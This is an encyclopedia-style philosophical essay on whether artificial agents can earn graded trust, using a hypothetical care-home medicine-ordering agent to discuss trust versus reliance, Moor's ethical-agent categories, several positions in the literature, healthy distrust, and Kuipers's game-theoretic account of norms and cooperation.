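# Whether and How Artificial Agents Can Earn Graded Trust

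## What does it mean for a machine to earn trust by degrees?

An artificial agent is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without step-by-step instruction. People who use such an agent, and other programs that interact with it, have to decide how much to leave to it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study this as a problem of trust. Some writers in machine ethics, which aims to give machines moral behaviour, hold that a machine has to earn trust gradually through its conduct, much as a new colleague does. Whether that idea applies to software depends a good deal on what "earning trust" means.

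In a hypothetical care home, a software agent orders the medicines. It reads the stock count and the residents' prescriptions, and it has four powers. It can draft an order, place the order with a supplier, substitute another product when the supplier has run out, and disclose residents' data, for instance when a pharmacy requires a date of birth before shipping. It deals with nurses, residents, and the suppliers' software agents, which send price quotes and questions.

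### The terms, in the care home

A nurse lets the agent place tonight's insulin order and goes off shift. She is the trustor, the one who trusts, and the agent is the trustee, the one she trusts to do a particular thing. Both roles can also be filled by programs. When a supplier's agent ships goods in reliance on an order from the home's agent, the supplier's agent is the trustor. This use of the term is a little broader than usual. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that the trustor in the research literature is typically human.

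The same nurse relies on the medicine fridge to stay cold. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will perform, with no moral claim on it. If the fridge breaks, she is short of insulin and annoyed, but the fridge has not wronged her. Trust goes further than reliance, because it means accepting vulnerability to another in the expectation that it will act well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Whether any machine could supply it is a separate dispute.

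Vulnerability is an important part of the definition. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that there is no trust where a person perceives no risk, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a program on a trivial task does not measure trust. A nurse who has counted the shelf herself and checks every line of the order before it is sent risks very little by using the agent. Accounts differ on whether such checking shows distrust. Many philosophers hold that past some threshold, the more one monitors, the less one trusts. Mayer and colleagues (1995), in an influential definition from psychology, describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. In the care home, most of this disagreement goes away once one specifies what the nurse trusts the agent to do. If she reads every order,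 she may well trust the agent to draft orders but not yet to place them.

Precautions differ from checking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance without trusting the teenager any less. A home can likewise keep three days' emergency stock in a locked cupboard without losing trust.

Trustworthiness is the property of the trustee that makes trust in it well placed, whether or not anyone trusts it. Jacovi and colleagues call an AI model trustworthy with respect to a contract, meaning a stated or implied undertaking about its behaviour, if it is capable of keeping that contract. The nurse's trust can change without the agent's trustworthiness changing, and vice versa. She can rely on an untrustworthy agent, or ignore a trustworthy one and do the ordering by hand.

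The contract defines part of what counts as acting well. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes it as covering the actions the agent has authority to take and how it should behave in taking them. Much of the rest is unwritten. Staff take it for granted that a supplier does not learn a resident's diagnosis unless the order requires it, and that a nurse hears about a substitution before a resident swallows it. These are norms, which are shared expectations about what one may, must or must not do, backed by approval or sanction. Staff may also expect the delivery van to be late on Fridays, but that is a forecast rather than a norm, because nobody thinks the van ought to be late.

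The record is the history of an agent's conduct that trustors use as evidence. For this agent, it would include the orders it drafted and placed, the substitutions it made, what each supplier asked about residents, and what the agent revealed in reply.

### Trusted to do what?

Trust usually means that someone trusts someone to do something. "The nurse trusts the agent" leaves out what the nurse trusts the agent to do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one may trust a neighbour to water a plant over the holidays but not to look after one's daughter. The manager of the care home may likewise trust the agent to reorder paracetamol but not to decide which supplier sees a resident's file.

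Faulkner argues in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* that this three-place form derives from a simpler one, in which we trust someone without trusting them to do anything in particular. His best example is an infant, who trusts its mother without thinking of any task. Others compare trust to love, since hardly anyone would say that Antony loved Cleopatra for some particular purpose. These arguments have some force for mothers and friends, but they matter much less for software that somebody installed to place orders.

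Jacovi and colleagues go further than most philosophers, holding that all trust between people and AI is trust in some contract, that anyone discussing such trust has to make the contract explicit, and that the contract includes its context. In their example, a program that sorts medical samples may do very well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with rarer features, although the task looks the same from outside. An ordering agent could have the same flaw. It might order standard adult doses correctly but make mistakes for the one resident with failing kidneys, who needs lower doses. "It orders medicines well" would then be true for most residents, but relying on it would endanger her. The third place in the relation therefore needs to specify the kind of drug and the kind of patient.

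### How sure, and how free

Suppose the manager has watched the agent for six months and puts the chance that it picks a suitable substitute at 999 in 1,000, for skin creams and blood thinners alike. She lets it swap creams on its own, but a pharmacist has to approve every swap of a blood thinner. Her rules are consistent because a bad swap of a cream means a rash and a return parcel, while a bad swap of a blood thinner could mean a fatal bleed.

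Everyday talk about trust often fails to distinguish its degree from its scope. The degree of trust is how confident the trustor is that the trustee will do a given thing, though a specific number for it is harder to justify than the manager example suggests. The scope of trust is which actions the trustee may take, and with how much supervision. The manager has the same degree of trust in both cases, but the scope is wide in one and narrow in the other. Baltes and colleagues describe a similar distinction in Mayer's model, in which whether the trustor actually takes a risk depends on both her level of trust and the risk she perceives.

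An agent can also be given latitude before anyone knows whether to trust it. On its first morning, nobody knows whether the agent is any good, but it can draft any number of orders because a nurse reads each one and a bad draft wastes only a minute of her time.

Besides danger, people's wish to decide for themselves is a reason to keep the agent's scope narrow. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor argues that a person would justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it for her. Many decisions in the care home are like this. The agent might predict better than a resident which of two equally safe supplement drinks she will finish, but the choice remains hers. Moor also allows for the opposite case. He thinks the human relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina was so incompetent that a robot might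 have distributed the aid more fairly. Where people do a job that badly, there is an argument for letting a machine decide more.

"Earning trust by degrees" can therefore mean either that the agent's good conduct raises someone's confidence in it or that this conduct widens what the agent is free to do. The manager could go from fairly sure to almost certain about the blood thinners without changing the pharmacist's role. The person who gains confidence may not be the one who grants permission, since the nurses watch the agent at work and the manager sets its limits.

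### What earning adds

People trust plenty of things that never earned it. Trust counts as earned when these conditions hold:

1. The trustor's attitude changes because of the agent's conduct.
2. The conduct is evidence that the agent is trustworthy.
3. The trustor could have withheld trust.

Much of this overlaps with what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust, which is trust caused by trustworthiness. They propose testing for it by measuring how much people trust a system, changing the system's actual quality (by handicapping it, say, or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the system's quality, and if it doesn't change, something other than trustworthiness was causing it.

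Jacovi and colleagues give a polished interface as their example of something else that can produce trust. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the interface does not improve the model's predictions. A user who trusts the model because of its interface would still trust it after someone had secretly ruined it. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. A friendly voice can have the same effect. If the nurses trust the ordering agent because it is cheerful and remembers their names, it has not earned that trust.

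A brand is a harder case. Suppose the manager trusts the agent because its maker has sold reliable pharmacy software for twenty years. That is some evidence, comparable to trusting a doctor because she graduated from a school with strict examinations, which Jacovi and colleagues accept as a legitimate ground. They also accept test results, an expert's word, and a look at the system's reasoning by someone able to follow it. Trust on any of these grounds can be warranted, but the agent has not yet done anything in this home, so any credit belongs to the maker or the examiners. Earned trust is narrower because it depends on what the agent has done in tasks relevant to the one in question, and a year of faultless paracetamol orders is only weak evidence of how it will handle insulin.

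Good evidence can also mislead. Baltes and colleagues describe a trustor who reasonably relies on reports of the trustee's performance, but someone has forged the reports. Her trust is justified but badly placed. Conversely, someone with no evidence can hit on the right level of trust by luck. If the agent's logs were forged, the manager would have done nothing wrong in believing them, but the agent would not have earned her confidence.

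The condition about withholding trust is easy to overlook. A resident who has no other source of medicine depends on the agent whether or not she trusts it, so her taking the tablets is not evidence of trust. The same goes for a nurse who presses "approve" forty times on a short-staffed night. Some studies, including ones with authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, make a similar mistake. Baltes and colleagues criticise them for treating a programmer's acceptance of machine-written code as a measure of trust. Programmers may also accept code because they are short of time, and many who use these tools say they distrust the tools' accuracy.

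When there is no conduct to judge yet, people sometimes trust first and hope that it does some good. Parents give the house keys to a teenager they half expect to misuse them, because they think being trusted will make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It requires a trustee who notices the trust and responds to it, which is doubtful for an ordering program. In Mayer's model, the initial level of trust comes from the trustor's general readiness to trust, which is higher in some people than in others. After that, outcomes change how able, well-meaning and principled the trustee appears. The political theorist Russell Hardin describes the trustor as making a rough estimate and correcting it as new evidence arrives. Critics reply that someone so open to bad news never trusts completely. That may be a serious objection when the subject is marriage, but such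 openness seems desirable in a manager deciding about blood thinners.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Machines differ in what they do with moral considerations, so they could not all earn trust in the same things. Moor sorts them into four kinds, and machine ethicists still start from his list. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the account before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do the same and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about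 something) and free will, as normal adult humans do.

A machine can be several kinds of ethical agent at once. A fixed block on any order above the maximum dose makes the care-home agent an implicit ethical agent. If a supplier's agent offered to speed up an urgent delivery in exchange for the resident's diagnosis, the home's agent would also have to be an explicit ethical agent to weigh her privacy against the delay. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Legal scholars have begun to ask whether the scheme is useful to them, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses it against the European Union's AI Act.

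Moor advises aiming for explicit agents and leaving full ones to speculation. He wants people to judge a machine's ethical competence as they would a person's, one area at a time, by comparing its decisions with human ones or by asking it to justify them. He prefers justifications because humans disagree so much about the right decision. For an agent with powers like these, that preference seems backwards, or at least incomplete. A program might justify its disclosures well and still leak birth dates, and people could discover this only by checking the record of what it disclosed.

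## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose the care-home manager reads everything the ordering agent has disclosed and finds nothing wrong. Many philosophers would say that she still does not trust the agent, however sure of it she has become, because trust is possible only between persons. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, calls this the prevailing view among philosophers who write about trust in AI. If they are right, nobody can trust a machine to any degree, and we need another word for what it earns by good conduct.

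### The sceptic's argument

In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Trust is reliance that the trustee can betray.
2. Only something that has goodwill, makes commitments or responds to being counted on can betray anyone.
3. Machines do none of this.
4. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

The idea that betrayal separates trust from reliance is usually traced to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which found scarcely a sketch of a moral theory of trust in the great moral philosophers and shaped much of the later work. Katherine Hawley, whom Donati quotes, compares a friend who carelessly breaks a vase left in her care with a shelf that collapses under it. The owner may feel betrayed by the friend and demand an apology, but these responses don't fit the shelf, just as they don't fit the care home's broken fridge.

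People can also be merely relied on. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, imagines a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again when he plans his break-in. By contrast, a man with a chronic illness who takes his worsening pain to his doctor of fifteen years trusts the doctor. Richard Holton locates the difference in the attitude of the person who relies. On his account, according to *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, trust is reliance from a participant stance. The idea comes from P. F. Strawson, who contrasted the way people treat one another as responsible participants, whom they can resent or feel grateful to, with the detached way they treat something they only need to predict or manage.

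Philosophers disagree about what a trustee needs to be capable of betrayal, and the second premise is a list of their answers. In a passage that Hatherley quotes, Baier says that when we trust someone, we rely on her good will rather than on her "dependable habits" or her fear. In 1996, Karen Jones required the trustor to be optimistic about the trustee's goodwill and to expect that the thought of being counted on will move the trustee. Jones's 2012 definition of trustworthiness does not mention goodwill. It requires competence in some domain and a readiness to treat the fact that someone is counting on you as a compelling reason to act. Hawley's answer is commitment. Russell Hardin thinks the trustee must take the trustor's interests into account because they are the trustor's.

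Hardin said he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Hatherley applies the same reasoning to medical AI. He argues that such systems have no motives, and therefore no goodwill or concern for anyone's interests, so saying we trust them is like saying we trust the sun to rise. He also argues that people would blame the designers or the hospital for a fatal misdiagnosis, not the program.

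Mark Ryan (2020), whom Donati quotes, sorts theories of trust into three kinds. A rational account requires only a well-founded expectation of performance. An affective account also requires the trustee to have some feeling towards the trustor, and a normative account adds that the trustee must be responsible for what it does. AI can satisfy the rational account, but Ryan thinks that account describes reliability rather than trust. He therefore wants people to either drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI".

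The distinction between trust and reliance matters to the sceptics because it could have practical consequences. Hatherley expects that if programs come to diagnose better than doctors, doctors will have a duty to defer to them. A patient would then depend mainly on something that cannot take on a doctor's obligations towards her, and the relationship that made her vulnerability bearable would weaken. This prediction may turn out wrong, since patients still trust doctors who defer to blood tests.

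### Does trust have to be open to betrayal?

Baier's own claim was slightly weaker. According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, she wrote that trust can be betrayed, "or at least let down", and not just disappointed, and most later writers have ignored the middle option. If being let down is enough, the first premise is too strong, and it is less obvious that machines fail the test. A nurse whose insulin order never went out might well say that the system had let her down. It is unclear, though, whether Baier meant being let down to be distinct from betrayal. In *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, she moves from treason to betrayal to let-down as if she were only choosing plainer words for the same thing.

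It also matters whether the test is for betrayal or for feeling betrayed. As *Betraying Trust* (2017) observes, philosophers who say that trust can be betrayed usually mean that it disposes people to feel betrayed, whereas friendship makes it possible for people actually to be betrayed. A resident who has chatted with a friendly program for a year could feel betrayed on learning that it had passed her diagnosis to a supplier. The sceptic can grant this and still deny that the program betrayed her, though the home may have.

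*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a difficulty for the other half of the premise, the claim that trust is a kind of reliance. People rely on things for practical reasons. When no pharmacist is on call, a nurse has an excellent reason to rely on the agent because there is nobody else, but this gives her no reason to trust it. If trust doesn't respond to practical reasons, it may not be a kind of reliance. This is a problem for Baier and Holton, but it does little to support the view that machines can be trusted, since it makes trust even more different from reliance.

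### Trust as a default

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani looked for an account of trust that could include machines. In 2011 they examined Holton's account and found it hard to extend to artificial agents or other non-human things. The participant stance involves responsibility from the outset, so anyone who takes it towards a program already treats the program as answerable for what it does.

The moral philosopher Margaret Urban Walker writes about trust that people barely notice they have. Someone who walks down a street without concern is trusting the other people on it, but nobody could list everything she trusts them to do, because indefinitely many norms are involved and she may discover one only when somebody breaks it. Walker calls this default trust, because people start with it and don't need an argument for it. It is diffuse when it isn't directed at anyone in particular. A nurse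 who hands out tablets from the morning delivery has diffuse trust in a warehouse, a driver, a labelling machine and the ordering agent, and she could not name half of them.

Buechner (2013), in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, models trust as five conditions on a trustor A and a trustee B: (1) A has a normative expectation that B will do something; (2) B is responsible for doing it; (3) A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly; (4) A's expectation can turn out to be mistaken; and (5) A develops a disposition to trust B once the first four conditions are in place. The last condition is a weakness because it uses the word "trust", which the model is meant to explain. A normative expectation is something one expects *of* somebody, and one can hold it without predicting that it will be met. For example, a manager may expect of a supplier that it report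 a shortage honestly while predicting that it won't.

Buechner also requires that trust save effort. A pedestrian who had to assess every passer-by as a possible attacker would struggle to get to the shops. Trust spares her that assessment as long as nothing is unusual, but she needs some way of noticing when something is. Buechner recognizes that if the pedestrian must first establish that people are trustworthy, she might have to do all the work that trust was supposed to save.

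The account no longer requires goodwill or a particular person who could betray the trust. It can therefore cover machines, but its second condition still requires responsibility. If B is the ordering agent, the sceptic will deny that it is responsible for anything, and the disagreement remains. If B is the whole network of people and programs behind the delivery, responsibility is easy to find, but the nurse then trusts the machine only as one part among many, if at all. Buechner and Tavani think that people can stand in normative relations even to fictional characters. Perhaps they can, but expecting better of Hamlet does not make him responsible. In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, Tavani nonetheless answers that people and artificial agents can trust each other, and uses Moor's four kinds of ethical agent to argue that they can do so at several levels.

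Default trust also fits poorly with the idea that trust has to be earned, because it is in place before the agent has done anything. It describes fairly well how staff will treat an ordering program by its third year, when nobody remembers deciding to let it run unsupervised, but the manager can't use it to judge whether that decision was right.

### Function in place of feeling

Another reply is that machines can be trustworthy even though they have no feelings or motives. According to Donati, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its function. Some of these obligations come from what the designer intended the machine to do, and others from the performance that keeps it useful enough for people to continue using it. An AI system is maximally trustworthy if its disposition to meet these obligations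 is as strong as possible, and other systems are trustworthy to the degree that they come close to this. Simion and Kelp also distinguish breadth, which is how many obligations the system meets, from depth, which is how firmly it is disposed to meet them.

Which properties matter depends on the job. A program that scores mortgage applications should be able to explain a refusal, because applicants need to know why the bank turned them down. A diagnostic program may not need to explain itself to patients who could not understand the explanation. Hatherley's comparison with the sun also fails, because nobody gave the sun a job and so there is nothing it ought to do, whereas an ordering program that orders the wrong insulin has failed by a standard that applies to it.

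The account is attractive for graded trust because its definition includes degrees. It has trouble with functions that are bad for the person who depends on the machine. If a supplier builds its agent to coax diagnoses out of other agents, the agent becomes more trustworthy by its designer's standard the better it does this. Simion and Kelp could reply that only the supplier has any reason to trust it, but that seems to concede Baier and Hardin's point that a trustee has to take account of the person who trusts. Donati similarly objects that the definition is so broad that it includes relationships with no moral side.

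The function of a general-purpose system is harder to identify. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) points out that people use large language models for purposes far beyond those developers trained them for, so the usual notions of reliability no longer work well. Fossa, another philosopher whom Donati discusses, argues that artificial agents cannot betray anyone because designers always fix their objectives, and an agent that cannot choose between competing goals can only malfunction. This argument fits a dosage calculator well but is less convincing for a program that people use for tasks its makers never thought of.

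Of the items on the sceptic's list, a machine could most nearly imitate responsiveness to being counted on, as Jones (2012) defines it. The ordering agent can register that a resident has one dose left and that a nurse is waiting, and can move that order to the front. The disagreement is over whether it thereby treats her need as a reason or only behaves as though it did. More programming would not settle this, because Hardin's imaginary automaton already does everything one could ask for and he still does not apply the word "trust" to it. The third premise therefore rests on a view about what motives are, not on a forecast about technology, so a better agent could not refute it. People who think a motive is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour have no reason to accept that view.

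### Coeckelbergh's social account

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, thinks much of the literature wrongly puts individuals before relationships. On what he calls the contractarian-individualist approach, separate individuals assess one another and create trust by deciding to give it. On his own phenomenological-social approach, people already live in relationships, and trust is part of those relationships before anyone assesses it. Often people cannot help trusting or mistrusting, regardless of the evidence.

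He accepts that trust between humans presupposes three things. They can use language, including the language of promises and expectations. They are free, so the trustor isn't forced to trust and the trustee could misuse that trust. And they already have a social relation. Robots have neither language nor freedom in the full sense, but he argues that they can appear to have both, and people may then respond to a robot as a "quasi-other", with a kind of virtual trust.

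Coeckelbergh thinks enough criteria remain to evaluate trust in robots that don't even appear human. These include whether the robot does what people expect of it, how it appears to them, what sort of relationship has developed around it, and how it changes the people who live with it. One can also treat the robot as an artificial agent and apply an analysis such as Mariarosaria Taddeo's, which was made for trust between programs. The answers vary between cultures. Using a robot to lift care home residents out of bed may seem sensible in one country and shameful in another.

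This is persuasive as a description, and it is probably closer to how nurses come to trust a program than any model in which they calculate odds. But two of the criteria concern how people react. Coeckelbergh holds that people trust robots that appear trustworthy, and that robots appear trustworthy by being good players in the social game. A cheerful manner would therefore count, though it does nothing to earn trust. Sweeney (2023), discussing Coeckelbergh's proposal, concludes that trust in social robots, unlike trust in humans, has to depend on an independent judgement of how reliable the product is.

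*Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) asks separately whether people can trust such robots, whether the robots can be trustworthy, and whether people should trust them. Coeckelbergh answers the first question well. The sceptic could accept that answer and still say that people who trust robots are making a mistake, though Coeckelbergh might doubt that anyone can judge this from outside the relationship.

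### Between a person and a shelf

Donati criticises both sides. The sceptics, she argues, treat an artificial agent as just another inanimate object, while Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness so broadly that it loses its moral content. She is more sympathetic to Zanotti and colleagues, who hold that trust in people and trust in AI are distinct notions with a common core. Both are based on reliability but also require an ethical dimension, and both offer some assurance to people who are vulnerable and cannot be certain.

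Donati bases her own argument on driverless cars. A passenger expects a lift to go up and down, but a passenger in a driverless car also depends on it to decide whether to protect the passenger or a pedestrian in a crash it cannot avoid. Donati argues that relying on something to make such choices well is unlike relying on a shelf, even though it would be a mistake to regard the car as a moral agent. She places artificial agents between ordinary objects and moral agents, on a spectrum that she admits is hard to define.

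The part of this argument that depends on the stakes is weak. A dam can kill more people than a car, yet nobody's reliance on a dam is halfway to trust. Donati anticipates a similar objection about landmines, and replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, assesses the situation and decides whether to attack. This is a better argument because it concerns the judgement that people hand over. The same difference separates the care home's fridge from an agent that decides whether a pharmacy really needs a resident's date of birth. The nurse now depends on how the agent weighs the resident's privacy, and "it works" doesn't fully describe what she hopes for. Still, a sceptic may ask whether the moral dimension belongs to the machine or to the people who chose how the car or the agent should weigh such things. Those people are full moral agents, and their choices could account for everything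 Donati has noticed.

Donati's spectrum places kinds of relationship between mere reliance and full trust. It does not measure degrees of trust, in the sense of how confident one party is in another. A new nurse can betray her manager and an ordering agent cannot, even if the manager is nearly certain about the agent and much less sure of the nurse.

### Healthy distrust

Both the sceptics and their opponents focus mostly on the machine. Paaßen and colleagues think this leaves out some of the best reasons for distrust. They describe a program that estimates a person's future risk of many illnesses, which a health insurer uses to raise her premium or refuse her cover. Independent agencies might have certified the program as accurate, fair and transparent, and its estimates might not in fact be too high. She could still reasonably distrust it, because the insurer would profit from overestimating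 her risk. She might also think that no machine should make such decisions.

They call this healthy distrust. It is a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting, and it is healthy when it is appropriate. Because the distrust is directed at a use rather than a system, the same program could deserve it at the insurer's but not at a hospital that offers early check-ups. It can also exist alongside trust. A nurse may trust the ordering agent with the tasks it was built for and distrust it with anything else.

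The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risk, which people take on by their own decisions, from danger, which comes from outside. Paaßen and colleagues use this distinction to separate those who deploy AI from those who have to live with it. The manager who installs the agent takes a risk, while the resident whose tablets it orders is exposed to a danger, because nobody asked her. In Luhmann's terms, only the manager can trust. It makes little sense to urge the resident to do so, but she can be critical of the home.

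There are good objections to healthy distrust, several of which Paaßen and colleagues raise themselves. People who distrust one thing have to trust another. A doctor who doubts a program's diagnosis is trusting her own experience, and someone with no experience of medicine or software has little to base healthy distrust on. Even people who have healthy distrust may be unable to act on it if their employer requires them to use the system. Healthy distrust may also delay useful tools while an institution waits for everyone's unease to pass, though Paaßen and colleagues reply that the history of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justifies some delay. A harder problem is that they include unease that comes before any reasoning, which makes healthy distrust difficult to tell from plain dislike of computers. They do ask that distrust of a technology bear some relation to what it does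 or is meant to do, which rules out the crudest cases but leaves many unclear.

This is a problem for graded trust, because an agent's record might be spotless and someone might still be right to distrust how an institution uses the agent. Accurate risk scores, however many there are, don't resolve the customer's complaint about what the insurer does with them.

### What survives if the sceptic is right

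Part of the dispute is a choice about how to use the word "trust". *Making Trust Safe for AI?* openly treats it as a choice, and asks whether the concept would still serve its purposes if we extended it to machines. Those purposes include distinguishing trust from reliance and tracking people's emotional responses. Someone who gives these purposes great weight will side with Ryan and Hatherley.

Even if the agent has no goodwill, the manager can still decide how confident to be in it and how much to let it do, and she can revise both in light of its conduct. A sceptic can call this earned, calibrated reliance, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the agent is, and keep every practical part of graded trust.

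If the agent can only be relied on, a set of moral claims on it disappears. The nurse cannot expect anything *of* the agent, in Buechner's sense, though she can predict what it will do and judge it by the standards of its function. If it leaks a birth date, it has not wronged the resident, it owes her no apology, and her resentment of it would be misplaced. Gratitude would be misplaced too. Nobody can appeal to the fact that she was counting on it. She may still want to learn from its logs what happened, but it does not owe her a justification. All these claims still hold against people, such as the manager who gave the agent its powers and the company that sold it.

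A lack of goodwill also matters in practice, because goodwill is part of the reason we give people discretion. Baier pointed out, as Buechner reports, that trustees need discretion because nobody can spell out in advance how they should look after what they have been given. Suppose a pharmacy asks for a resident's date of birth, and the resident moved to the home to get away from a violent husband who works at that pharmacy. A decent nurse who knew this would hesitate even if no rule covered the case, but an agent that had made a thousand faultless disclosures might send the date. If the agent has no goodwill, the manager needs another reason to expect it to hesitate, and its record on ordinary requests does not provide one. Until she has such evidence, she has good reason to have it answer routine requests and refer unusual ones to a nurse.

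## Is morality negotiated rather than fixed?

Suppose the ordering agent refers the pharmacy's unusual request to a nurse, and she refuses to send the resident's date of birth. The tablets arrive a day late. A colleague blames her for not asking the resident first, she answers that there was no time, and the argument goes on for several handovers. By the end of the month the staff have agreed that nobody gives a pharmacy personal details until the resident has approved that pharmacy, but the agent's instructions don't include this new norm.

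People who call morality negotiated may be making any of three claims. The descriptive claim is that the norms people hold change through argument, blame and excuse. The practical claim is that acting well takes judgement, because nobody can write a code that covers every case. The metaethical claim is that agreement makes moral judgements true.

Someone can accept the descriptive and practical claims and reject the metaethical one. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can grant that opinions about morality change and that applying even a true principle takes judgement. If a realist ran the care home, her ordering agent would still have to learn about the new norm, or it would keep sending birth dates as it did last year. It would also meet cases that no instruction covers, where it would have to propose something, give a reason, listen to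 the objection and change course. This is the kind of negotiation that matters for design, and it doesn't depend on what makes moral claims true.

The descriptive claim is the easiest to accept. *Taking Turing by surprise?* (Delacroix, 2018) describes norms as something people inherit and continuously reformulate in daily life. They do this partly through excuses. If a nurse reveals a diagnosis over the phone and her colleagues accept that the ambulance crew needed it, the norm of confidentiality has gained an exception that nobody set out to create.

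### Kuipers on what morality is for

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2018) argues that morality and other norms are a society's means of encouraging trustworthy conduct. In his account, a society gains its resources through cooperation, which needs trust because partners can exploit one another. This reverses the common view that morality is the foundation of good behaviour and trust is the result. His simplest example is the norm of keeping to one side of the road, which makes travel faster and safer for everybody. Before the early twentieth century people could drive anywhere on the road, and if they still did, everyone would have to drive slowly and there would still be crashes. Similarly, people who can count on others not to rob or kill them save most of what they would have spent on defence.

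In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) tries to explain several norms that seem to have little to do with cooperation. Business clothes signal membership of a group, which others take as evidence of trustworthiness. Care for old and disabled people gives resources to those who cannot repay them, but Kuipers thinks it rests on each member's trust that the community will support her too when she can no longer contribute. People with that assurance are freer to take risks for others or spend years raising children.

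Unlike him, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues claim that cooperation is all there is to morality. They tested this idea on descriptions of 60 societies, which almost always mentioned the cooperative behaviours they had predicted, and always in positive terms. The philosopher Allen Buchanan calls their view the Cooperation Dogma, and critics cite norms about sex, disgust, dead bodies and the treatment of cattle in India as counterexamples. Such norms can bear even on the work of an ordering program. A resident may refuse gelatine capsules for religious reasons, and if an agent swapped her tablets for capsules, it (or the home) would wrong her even if the swap didn't affect anyone's cooperation.

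Kuipers also describes how a consensus changes. Someone acts, then explains the decision to someone else, who learns from it if it was good. If it was bad, the speaker may notice the mistake while explaining, or the listener may correct it. Even if the speaker refuses to learn, the listener has seen a bad example. Explanation mostly leads individuals to adopt what their society already believes, but it can also spread new views. Once enough people share a new view, Kuipers expects the society to reach a tipping point, after which its consensus can change "with startling speed".

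This is plausible, though he gives no estimate of where the tipping point lies, and bad ideas can spread the same way as good ones. Software could also change the process, because an agent installed in a thousand homes could give the same explanation in all of them, while a nurse who explains her decision reaches the people on her shift.

### Why confidence is not enough

Kuipers illustrates the problem of cooperation with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells and invite each to testify against the other. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. The numbers are years in prison, written as losses, with yours first.

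| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **You defect** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Let *p* be the probability that your partner cooperates, which here is also your degree of trust in him. Your expected results are:

- If you cooperate: −1 × *p* − 4 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 4
- If you defect: 0 × *p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 3

Testifying shortens your expected sentence by exactly one year, whatever *p* is. If you think your partner is as likely to talk as not, you expect 2.5 years for silence and 1.5 for testifying. If you are certain that he will stay silent, you expect one year for silence and none for testifying. Your partner can make the same calculation, so two people who each care only about their own sentence both testify and serve three years each, when they would have served one if both had stayed silent.

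Kuipers writes that to reach the cooperative outcome, you must trust your partner to cooperate too. This is correct about the fear of being exploited, but trusting your partner does not reduce the other obstacle, the temptation to exploit them. Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, comes closer to covering both obstacles when he adds that trust is useful only if the partners are trustworthy.

A norm can make cooperating the better choice. Suppose that anyone who testifies also suffers a sanction as bad as *s* years in prison, perhaps his friends' contempt or the loss of future partners. Defecting now yields 3*p* − 3 − *s*, and cooperating is better whenever *s* is more than 1. Kuipers makes a similar repair in his 2022 paper by adding 1 to the value of cooperating and subtracting 1 from the value of defecting. Cooperating then yields 3*p* − 3 and defecting 3*p* − 4, which swaps their original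 values. He replies to readers who complain that this is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma that this is the point, because the original model left out trustworthiness.

Kuipers later concedes that the repair depends on the size of the reward and penalty. In his 2023 version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If a player believes the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 4*p* + 1. The gain from defecting is therefore 1 + *p*, which rises with confidence in the partner. A sanction of 1.5 would deter players who think their partner is more likely to defect than to cooperate. It would fail between players who trust each other completely, because each would expect to gain 2 by defecting.

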